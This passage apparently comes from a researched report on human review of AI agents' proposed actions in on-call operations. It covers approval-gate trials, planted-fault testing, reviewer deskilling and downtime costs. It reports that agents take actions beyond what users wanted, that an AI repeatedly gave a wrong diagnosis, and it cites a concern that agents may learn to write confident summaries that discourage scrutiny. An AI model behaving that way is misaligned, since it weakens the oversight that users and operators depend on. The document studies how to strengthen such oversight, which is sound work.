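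The fall in the catch rate could still partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers reached the fiftieth. Testers who read every prompt work slowly and may stop after twenty, so a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth would have been clicking quickly from the start. The catch rate would then fall even if nobody became less attentive. A cleaner trial would give everyone at least 55 prompts and randomly place the dangerous one fifth or fifty-fifth.

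Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses. If all the testers had refused commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and would still have missed about 874 instead of 910. Busse and colleagues' pop-up experiment had a similar result, in that most of the inattention was present from the start.

### Reasons for caution about the 13.6%

The testers had no stake in the code, and approving a destructive command was arguably reasonable for anyone who realised that nothing in the test environment mattered. Even a bonus of at most 50 cents reduced errors in Busse and colleagues' experiment, and an engineer looking at a live database has much more to lose. It's also unclear how expert the testers were, because Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart.

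A second gap is that the trial gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier had wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, and had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But these were different actions from those in the trial, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. There is no false-alarm figure for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity.

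Anthropic published the result on 7 August 2026, in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most plans a week later. The company had an obvious interest in manual review scoring poorly. In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11%. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

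Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if engineers reviewing such changes do much better than these testers did. They may well do better, but the trial provides no evidence that they do.

### Why other people caught 60%

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a far higher catch rate among people with no software background. In one part of the experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions by an agent during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 60% of those and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

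Several things made the job easier than the one Anthropic's testers had. Bad actions were common (39% of the total), the session was short, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Participants also had nothing to do besides supervise the agent. Yan didn't vary these conditions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Participants refused 79% of the agent's requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of its requests to call the airport and confirm the flight. Whether a test finds careful review or rubber-stamping can therefore depend on which faults it plants, and a catch rate applies only to those faults. The phone call is also debatable as a fault, since many users would welcome it.

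Asking people how well they supervise can't replace testing them. In Yan's study, participants who set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 points less overreach than those asked to approve each action, but the two groups' ratings of their own control didn't reliably differ.

### Threat images at airports

The oldest large-scale version of the idea is threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a real passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Maguire and Dunn evaluated an early checked-baggage version for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Many countries now require threat image projection, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger.

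When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was an artificial image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the image removed. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* says the system is meant to keep officers attentive and to evaluate them, though the evidence is much better for its use in evaluation.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items. A screener whose score on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. An earlier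 study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Projected threats are good for telling stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate everyone's detection rate. Screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, probably in part because some of the images look fake. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the images from one airport to be unrealistic.

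It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better. Their hit rate rose over the four years, to about 90%, but this could reflect experience, training, better recruitment or familiarity with the images. An average screener saw about 345 projected threats every six months, or 2,760 in four years. The airport's two image libraries held about 500 different objects in total, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. A screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each object four or five times. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate learning to find threats from learning the library, and they had no comparison group of screeners working without projection.

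Laboratory experiments suggest that adding targets helps people find rare ones. But in the bursts that worked, half the images contained a target, while this airport projected threats into 2.9% of bags. That is still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to be strong.

Projection data can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. On-call teams have no comparable data, and a first step would be to record how often reviewers catch planted faults in each hour of a shift.

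### What simulated phishing adds

Simulated phishing has been studied with a control group, which the airport data lack. In these exercises, a company sends its staff fake malicious emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a training page. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation for eight months in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw an ordinary error message when they clicked.

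Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who did complete an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

The choice of phishing email affected click rates far more than the training did. Some emails drew clicks from 1% or 2% of employees and others from more than 30%. A company that sent a hard-to-spot email in January and an obvious one in June would see its click rate fall sharply even if its staff had learned nothing. An operations team could see a similar false improvement if it planted a subtle dependency error one month and an obviously wrong server name the next.

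Ho and colleagues also describe two studies by Lain and colleagues. In the first, which covered 14,000 employees, those who received training failed more often than those who didn't. In the second, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning of consequences for future failures. The training may have helped only by reminding employees that phishing exists. If the same is true of approvals, a planted fault would work mainly by reminding engineers that the agent can be wrong, and a long lesson after each miss would add nothing.

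Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest the same thing. One person recalled that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The researchers don't know how long that kind of alertness lasts.

### A scheme for an on-call team

Nobody appears to have published results from planting faulty proposals in an on-call team's approval queue. The scheme below uses ideas from airport security tests and phishing exercises and is meant to avoid their mistakes.

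The faults should come from the team's own history: proposals that engineers rightly denied, fixes that failed, and near misses. They should include several kinds, such as a wrong target, outdated evidence, a missing dependency, and a restart that would hide the real cause, because in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, people got better only at finding the kind of target the researchers had added. Before a fault is used, two engineers who are off the rota should confirm that a careful reader could detect it from the screen and its links in a minute or so, so that catching it doesn't depend on luck.

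Suppose an alert reports slow responses in a staging environment, the copy of a service that a team uses for trials, and the agent proposes restarting the web app there. The software that runs the gate holds this proposal back and first shows the engineer a version whose command names the production app. An engineer who compares the command with the alert can see the mismatch.

Approving a planted proposal must not affect production. Relying on one piece of software to intercept the command would be unwise, since that software could crash. A safer design never issues credentials for a planted proposal, so the command can't reach the live service. This also removes the need to name a nonexistent server, which an engineer could learn to recognise as a sign of a test.

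The gate should reveal the test as soon as the engineer approves or denies the proposal. One sentence is enough: "Test: the alert came from staging, but this command would have restarted production." The gate then shows the real proposal. If the reveal were delayed, an engineer who had approved might tell colleagues that a restart was under way, and one who had denied might start looking for another fix.

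The team shouldn't plant faulty proposals during severe incidents, because no measurement justifies making an outage longer for customers, even by half a minute. This means the tests won't show the team how people review under the worst pressure, when a bad approval could do the most harm. Practice outages on a copy of the system can teach it some of this. The team also shouldn't wake anyone just to run a test, though it could plant a fault in a minor incident that had already woken someone.

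The team should keep results out of individual appraisals. It can store monthly totals without names and show each engineer their own results privately. It should also announce the scheme in advance. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the projected threats, and their scores still predicted how they performed in covert tests.

Finally, the team needs to count false alarms, a figure missing from both Anthropic's trial and the airport data. Someone could review the ordinary proposals that engineers denied each month and judge how many were sound.

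### How many faults to plant

Suppose five engineers share the rota of the example team with 400 proposals a month, and the team plants ten faults a month. After two months, the engineers have caught 10 of the 20 planted faults. Their estimated catch rate is 50%, but the result is consistent with a range of true rates. The table gives the exact 95% interval for a team that catches half of its planted faults, assuming the tests are independent.

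| Planted faults | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 25 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

Twenty tests are too few to distinguish mediocre review from fairly good review. Splitting them by kind of fault makes the estimates even less precise, because catching three out of five wrong-target faults is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

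These tests can still expose an approval step that catches few faulty proposals. A team with a true catch rate of 14%, like Anthropic's testers, would catch seven or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time, while a team with a rate of 60% would do so more than 99% of the time. Two months of testing might be enough for a manager to find out whether approval is a formality.

Detecting a change takes longer. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 40%, the team would need about 97 planted faults before the change and 97 after it, or almost ten months of testing on each side. Ten similar teams could run the same number of tests in two months. A vendor with hundreds of customers could compare two prompt layouts in weeks, if the customers agreed.

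Two planted faults a month per on-call engineer are far too few for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per airport screener were enough to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. That is a common minimum for comparing groups. Scores that affect someone's job should reach at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. At two planted faults a month, an engineer would need over four years to reach 100 and almost nine to reach 214. The airport figures may not carry over exactly, but a yearly appraisal would make sense only if they were about nine times too high for engineers. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommended pooling data and using a large, representative library of threats.

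Engineers' catch rate on planted faults, combined with the ordinary approval log, also gives an estimate of how many real faults they approved. If they rightly denied four real proposals in a month and their catch rate is 50%, they probably received about eight faulty ones and approved the other four. With an interval of 27% to 73% for the catch rate, the total could be from about 5 to 15, and chance variation in the four denials widens that range. The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, as at the airport, engineers are approving more real faults than the estimate suggests.

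Yu and colleagues suggest an easier check: flagging reviewers with long runs of approvals. But if 2% of proposals are faulty, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 36% chance of approving any given 50 in a row. Planting a fault in the middle of the run would give much better evidence of whether the reviewer is checking the proposals.

### Trust, workload and learning to spot the tests

Some engineers will resent being tested by their own tools, especially at night. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing exercises caused stress and fatigue, but also interviews in which employees who had recently been through such exercises viewed them favourably. Being open about the tests probably matters a lot, as does the promise about appraisals. One manager who uses the results against an engineer could turn a whole team against the tests.

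Tests could also change how engineers treat real proposals. An engineer who knows that the gate blocks planted faults might approve a doubtful command, assuming it's probably a test. Similarly, an airport screener may wrongly assume that a bag contains no threat at all once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want covert tests to continue.

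Ten more decisions a month, at half a minute each, would take the whole team only five minutes. Extra caution could be a bigger drawback. To take invented but plausible figures, if the tests raised the catch rate on the eight real faults from 50% to 60%, but also raised wrongful denials of sound proposals from 1% to 3%, the team would stop 0.8 more bad fixes a month and hold up about eight more good ones. The tests would then be worthwhile only if a bad fix did about ten times as much harm as a delayed good one. That is certainly true of deleting a database, but it might not be true of restarting a minor service.

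The objection that engineers will learn to spot the tests is harder to answer, because baggage screeners apparently do. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the whole system. Engineers might likewise recognise a planted proposal by its wording, its timing or a missing link. Recognising it is no problem if they do so by opening the memory graph and finding that it contradicts the proposal, since the approval gate exists to prompt that check, but they learn nothing useful from noticing an odd typeface.

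A team can test whether engineers recognise planted proposals. It could remove the graphs and logs from a mix of real and planted proposals and ask engineers from another team to identify the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the planted proposals need rewriting. The team could also compare catch rates for new and reused faults. If only the rate for reused faults rises, engineers are memorising those faults.

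The team could come closest to a covert test by misleading the agent instead of the engineer. On a copy of the system, it could leave an outdated wiki page like the one behind Amazon's retail incident and let the agent write its own bad proposal. This takes more work to arrange, but the proposal would show no signs of being faked because the agent would really have made the mistake.

### A proposal to use such tests in finance

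*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft that the non-profit MLCommons circulated in September 2026, would give planted faults a formal role. It proposes that banks document how much each of their agents does without human involvement. A bank could list an agent as needing human approval only if the approval logs showed real review, with reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting the agent's proposals. Otherwise, the bank would have to list the agent in a more autonomous tier. The draft's list of uses includes IT operations and incident response.

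The draft describes a source of evidence called "habituation testing", in which a bank periodically inserts materially incorrect but harmless proposals, intercepts them and measures how many its reviewers catch. The draft does not require such tests, but says that they, along with approval times and rejection rates, "may be important to consider". It adds that the tests need calibration, labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

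The draft sets no pass mark, and a high one would take many planted faults to prove. To show with 95% confidence that their catch rate is above 80%, reviewers would have to catch 14 planted faults in a row. For 90%, they would need 29. Both of the draft's worked examples expire after a month at most. If every renewal needed fresh evidence, a team that planted ten faults a month could not show a catch rate above 80% with that confidence, even if its reviewers caught all ten.

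The draft lists as an open question whether these tests predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real work. The airport data, the best evidence so far, suggest that the tests have a limited use. A bank could reasonably use a fixed mix of planted faults to compare teams or track one team over time, but it shouldn't tell a regulator that reviewers who catch 80% of planted faults also catch 80% of real ones.

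## Studies of skill loss among people who supervise automation

Engineers who can spot a planted fault today mostly learned how by repairing services themselves. If an agent takes over the repairs, their knowledge could fade, and new engineers might never acquire it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

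Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. The operator therefore takes over after a long time without practice, when something has gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.

A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while one who has only been watching tends to overshoot and have to correct. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant has just been doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas an on-call engineer may have five minutes to respond.

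Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. On-call teams may now be relying on skills their engineers learned by fixing incidents manually, so a team that is good at catching bad fixes this year won't necessarily be good at it in ten years.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies. She makes an exception that might apply to approval gates, writing that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience through their normal work. If five engineers share the example team's 400 proposals a month, each sees 80. That could be a lot of practice, but Bainbridge also warns that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves.

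### Why judging a fix takes much of the skill of making one

Someone approving fixes at Anthropic has to know that losing a cache can look like higher demand. The company's servers cache intermediate results to avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for every new word. When they lose the cache, they have to redo that work, and the graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, Claude attributed the increase to higher demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times.

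A proposal to add servers would come with an accurate graph and a plausible reason. To reject it, the approver would have to think of the cache, just as an engineer would to find the right fix unaided. Palcuie expects that a new team member would accept the wrong explanation immediately.

The two skills don't overlap completely. An approver doesn't need to remember the command for adding a server, and a good proposal can make checking easier than diagnosing, as in Fok and Weld's example of a maze with the path drawn in. But a proposal based on a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to include the evidence for the right one, so the approver has to know where else to look.

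### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience. They flew with different amounts of automation, beside a copilot who carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. The table shows how often they missed a target while arriving at an airport. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

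| Target missed | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The level of automation had no statistically significant effect here, but each percentage was based on 48 targets, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised without any of these aids, so their handling skills had lasted with little use. Pilots flew less reliably when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busier task in which they missed 38% of speed targets in one of the two manual conditions and 6% in the other.

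The pilots' thinking skills held up less well than their hand-flying. Casner and colleagues had them navigate without the flight computer, a skill none of them had been practising. All but one could still tune the radio beacon, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude targets, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet for misses during the hand-flown arrival. An error that large looks more like a forgotten step than clumsy flying. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots had more trouble recognising these failures, and tracking their position without a map, than they had flying by hand.

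Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that extensive use of automation causes pilots to lose these cognitive skills. The experiment can't quite establish that, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group that had flown without automation. But all 16 pilots reported thorough early training in navigating by radio beacon, so a loss is likely. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots retained their control skills, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

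Whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how much attention they pay while using automation. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more while using automation did worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they supervise the automation actively. Another possible explanation is that pilots who were weaker at navigation were happier to leave it to the computer.

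For an on-call engineer, typing a rollback command is like steering, and working out which service is failing is like navigating. If the comparison holds, engineers will lose the ability to diagnose faults, which is the skill an approver needs, before the ability to carry out fixes.

### A fall in polyp detection

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths called polyps. The doctors already had this skill, but after a period of working with AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28% to 22%, according to Elizabeth (2026) in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz.

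In this field, a detection rate is normally the share of patients in whom the doctor finds a growth, so 28% doesn't mean that doctors missed growths in the other 72%. The rate is more like an approver's denial rate than the share of bad fixes an approver catches, because nobody knows how many growths there were to find. It can fall because doctors search less well, but also because patients are healthier or doctors have less time for each examination.

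Elizabeth attributes the drop to lack of practice. The two percentages could also have a milder explanation, that the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth. A few weeks without the software might break that habit, but a lost skill would need retraining. An engineer who has come to rely on an agent's summary could have either problem.

### Programmers who didn't learn in the first place

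In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before, so they had no skill with it to lose. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. Afterwards, all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI.

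The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could be slight or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance.

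The gap was widest on debugging questions, which most resemble judging a fix. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to resolve them alone. They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
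| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People in the last row worked rather like an engineer who keeps asking an agent what is wrong and accepts the answer. But there were only four of them, and they chose to work that way, so they may have been weaker programmers who needed more help and would have scored badly anyway. The newsletter Engineer's Codex calls the scores in the smallest groups statistically meaningless, which seems fair for an average of two people's scores.

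It also objects that the quiz left out writing code, the task AI helps with most, and that absorbing a 35-minute tutorial isn't skill formation. The first objection matters little for an approver, who has to read and diagnose more than write. The second is stronger. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills form over months or years, and that their participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for work. They expect agents that do whole tasks to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, but they haven't tested this.

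Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn the same amount overall by completing a third more tasks. An engineer can approve more fixes than they could devise, but if they learn almost nothing from each approval, the extra volume won't make up for it.

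Other trials have found mixed effects of AI assistance on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. People who asked for explanations gained most in the first experiment, while those who asked for solutions instead of hints were harmed most in the other trials. These patterns match Shen and Tamkin's, but they are only suggestive because participants again chose how to use the assistant. Unless it is designed differently, an approval gate gives the engineer a finished solution.

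### Accounts from people who work on call

The evidence of skill loss in operations teams comes from practitioners' accounts, not measurements. Palcuie asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. In Palcuie's experience, senior responders are good because they have been through incidents that went badly. Junior responders used to learn on the easier incidents, which agents take over first.

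Palcuie also describes a case that points the other way. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months, and hadn't yet trained for on-call work, used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. AI clearly made this newcomer more effective that day, but the case doesn't show whether the newcomer could find the next cause without it.

Elizabeth reports feeling "rust" after turning to AI first for every task, and distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", or never acquiring it. An experienced engineer whose skills have faded may need only a refresher, while someone who has never diagnosed an outage needs to be taught how.

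In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that AI will shorten most incidents, but that complex ones will take much longer because responders will have lost touch with their systems. Companies could check this prediction. Kalache works at Rootly, which sells incident-management software.

If a team measured skill by the average time engineers take to resolve an incident, it would find a decline after an agent took over the easy incidents, even if nobody had become less skilled. Suppose a team has 80 easy incidents that take 30 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take three hours each, an average of one hour. Once the agent handles all the easy ones, the engineers' average rises to three hours. To detect a real decline, the team would have to compare incidents of similar difficulty or give engineers the same kind of drill each year.

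### Whether manual skill is worth preserving

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, reliability engineers at Google, call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale. They want engineers to design the limits on agents, prepare the data for testing them and govern what they do. There is a good case for this, because time spent practising repairs that an agent does well could be used to prevent the failures.

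But Google's system still depends on people who can diagnose faults. If AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer. It also needs engineers to approve critical operations and experts to verify its Gold data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain where future engineers will learn to diagnose faults once agents handle the routine incidents. A company with three serious outages a year doesn't have enough unusual failures for them to learn from, though Google may.

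Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on automation have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question it, and so gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train an agent using approvals as a measure of success, and tired or less skilled people approve whatever sounds fluent, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

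This is a position paper with no experiment, and some of its evidence is only distantly related to approval gates, such as developers' descriptions of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. Its slogan claims more than the aviation evidence supports. The pilots' results suggest that passive supervision harms skill and that active supervision may preserve it. Engineers who approve fixes practise diagnosis only when they investigate first, for example by opening the memory graph and looking for another cause.

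Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. That is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people's skills will decline. They also answer the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, arguing that people need the abilities at risk to evaluate an explanation. The cache example supports this argument, since a clearer account of the wrong diagnosis would only make it more persuasive.

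There is less to disagree about if "manual intervention" means carrying out a repair by hand, because few people would defend making engineers memorise commands. The remaining dispute is whether engineers should spend paid time keeping up their diagnostic skills when an agent is usually quicker. Goedecke, who agrees that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, guesses that they might need to spend 20% of their time studying their code by hand, which could be expensive.

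### Incident drills

Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators intervene least often.

Rootly and Uptime Labs offer a software version. According to Kalache, an engineer takes charge of a simulated outage at an online shop, investigates with monitoring tools, and deals with colleagues played by language models. Kalache gives no data on whether the practice helped engineers handle later incidents better.

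The case for drills rests mainly on aviation. Under US rules, airline captains must have training or a proficiency check every six months. Kalache also cites TransAsia Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how quickly a wrong diagnosis can become fatal, but it's weaker evidence for drills because the industry already trained pilots on simulators.

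The 1971 experiment suggests roughly how often to hold drills. If cognitive skills deteriorate noticeably within four months, an annual drill is probably too infrequent. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether, so an engineer who examines proposals carefully might need less practice.

Drills also need variety. Bainbridge points out that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, and that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. A drill that replays last year's outage mostly tests whether people remember it. A more useful drill would hide an unfamiliar fault in a copy of the system, let it develop over half an hour, and have engineers find the cause without the agent.

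### Agent-free shifts and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, but they don't test either. The closest support comes from Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people who worked without AI learned more. Those people were beginners, so the experiment doesn't show that an occasional unaided shift would preserve an expert's skill.

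Agent-free shifts would also make real outages longer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that at Google, dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut the time to mitigation by about 44% for the incidents they support. By that figure, an incident that takes 30 minutes to mitigate with the dashboard would take about 54 without it. That delay is hard to justify to customers during a serious failure, so a team should limit unaided work to minor incidents, test systems and faults that are already under control.

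Rotation can reduce practice if too many engineers share the work. Palcuie says that Google deliberately kept its on-call teams small instead of having 50 or 100 engineers each take a turn once a year. People who expected another page soon had a reason to fix the underlying fault. A large rota would give everyone more rest from approvals, but each engineer would see so few incidents that they might never get to know the system. Moving a small group between assisted and unassisted work avoids this problem.

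### Diagnosing first

A less demanding option is to hide the agent's diagnosis for a few minutes while the engineer records their own. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, committing to a judgement first was one of the designs that, on average, helped people resist wrong advice. The experiment measured immediate decisions, not whether people kept a skill over months, but the design does at least make engineers practise diagnosis, the skill that seems to fade fastest.

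Suppose the example team did this for 20 of its 400 monthly proposals, choosing ones where a short delay would do no harm. If each took 15 minutes, it would take the whole team five hours a month, or one hour per engineer.

The team could also measure skill directly by comparing each written diagnosis with the cause it later confirmed. As with planted faults, detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% would take about 97 diagnoses before and 97 after. At 20 diagnoses a month, collecting each set would take about five months, compared with ten for planted faults. The team should choose each month's 20 proposals at random from the suitable ones and keep the mix of incidents similar in both sets. Otherwise, a fall might only mean that the agent had started handling the easy incidents alone.

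## What waiting for approval costs in downtime

An engineer can spend 15 minutes on a diagnosis only when customers aren't waiting for the service. During an outage, the wait for approval adds to the downtime, so an approval gate can cause more minutes of downtime than it prevents.

### Where the minutes go

Before approving a fix at night, an engineer has to wake up to the page, get to a laptop, and read and check the proposal. Published figures mostly cover the time before the engineer starts reading. In *What does good incident management look like?*, the software vendor incident.io analyses more than 100,000 incidents and finds a typical delay of four to five minutes between the first alert and the first message from a person, and nearly twice that overnight. Some engineers start debugging before they write anything, so they may start work sooner than these figures suggest.

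Paging settings account for some of the delay. incident.io's *Customers over control* describes its writer's own settings, which send a push notification and a text message immediately and trigger a phone call two minutes later. Teams that run critical systems can require a very fast response. In a Google podcast, an engineer recalls a network team that expected people to be working at a computer within three minutes of a page.

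Reading and checking take less time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the screen showed. But those volunteers hadn't just woken up. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, typically takes 15 to 30 minutes to wear off, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*. It is worst immediately after waking, particularly between 3 and 5 a.m. (*A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*), and the prod-api alert came at 3:47.

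How much of this delay lengthens the outage depends on when the agent sends the page. If it pages the engineer at the first alert and investigates in the meantime, then, counting from the alert,

added wait = max(0, time until engineer is ready − time until proposal is ready) + time to read, check and decide

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's diagnostic agent takes a median of seven minutes to reach a first useful hypothesis and about 15 to reach a conclusion. Suppose an agent and an engineer are alerted at the same time, the agent has a fix ready after seven minutes, and reviewing it takes one minute. An engineer who is ready after five minutes adds only the minute of review. At night, an engineer who needs nine minutes adds three, because the fix waits two minutes before the review starts.

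If the agent doesn't page anyone until the fix is ready, the same engineer adds ten minutes to the outage. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, describes this arrangement, in which the agent investigates and prepares a code change while the engineer sleeps, and only then sends a page. In this example, the later page lets the engineer sleep seven minutes longer but prolongs the outage for customers by the same amount.

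### How quickly waiting uses up the budget

If a team promises 99.9% availability over a 30-day month, its service can be down for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes. Ten outages with a five-minute wait for approval in each would cause 50 minutes of downtime, even if every repair were instantaneous.

| Monthly availability | Downtime allowed | Five-minute waits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 216 minutes | 43 |
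| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8 |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 4 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 0 |

Ten complete outages would be a bad month for most teams, and many proposals concern services that still partly work. If a team measures availability by the share of requests that succeed, a five-minute wait while 10% of requests fail uses half a minute of the budget. If prod-api was still answering normally at 94% memory, waiting caused no downtime until the memory ran out. An agent that states how long the service can safely wait, as in the rewritten restart proposal, helps the engineer decide how long to spend checking the proposal.

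### When a gate saves more time than it costs

A gate reduces total downtime if

share faulty × catch rate × extra outage from a faulty fix > average wait

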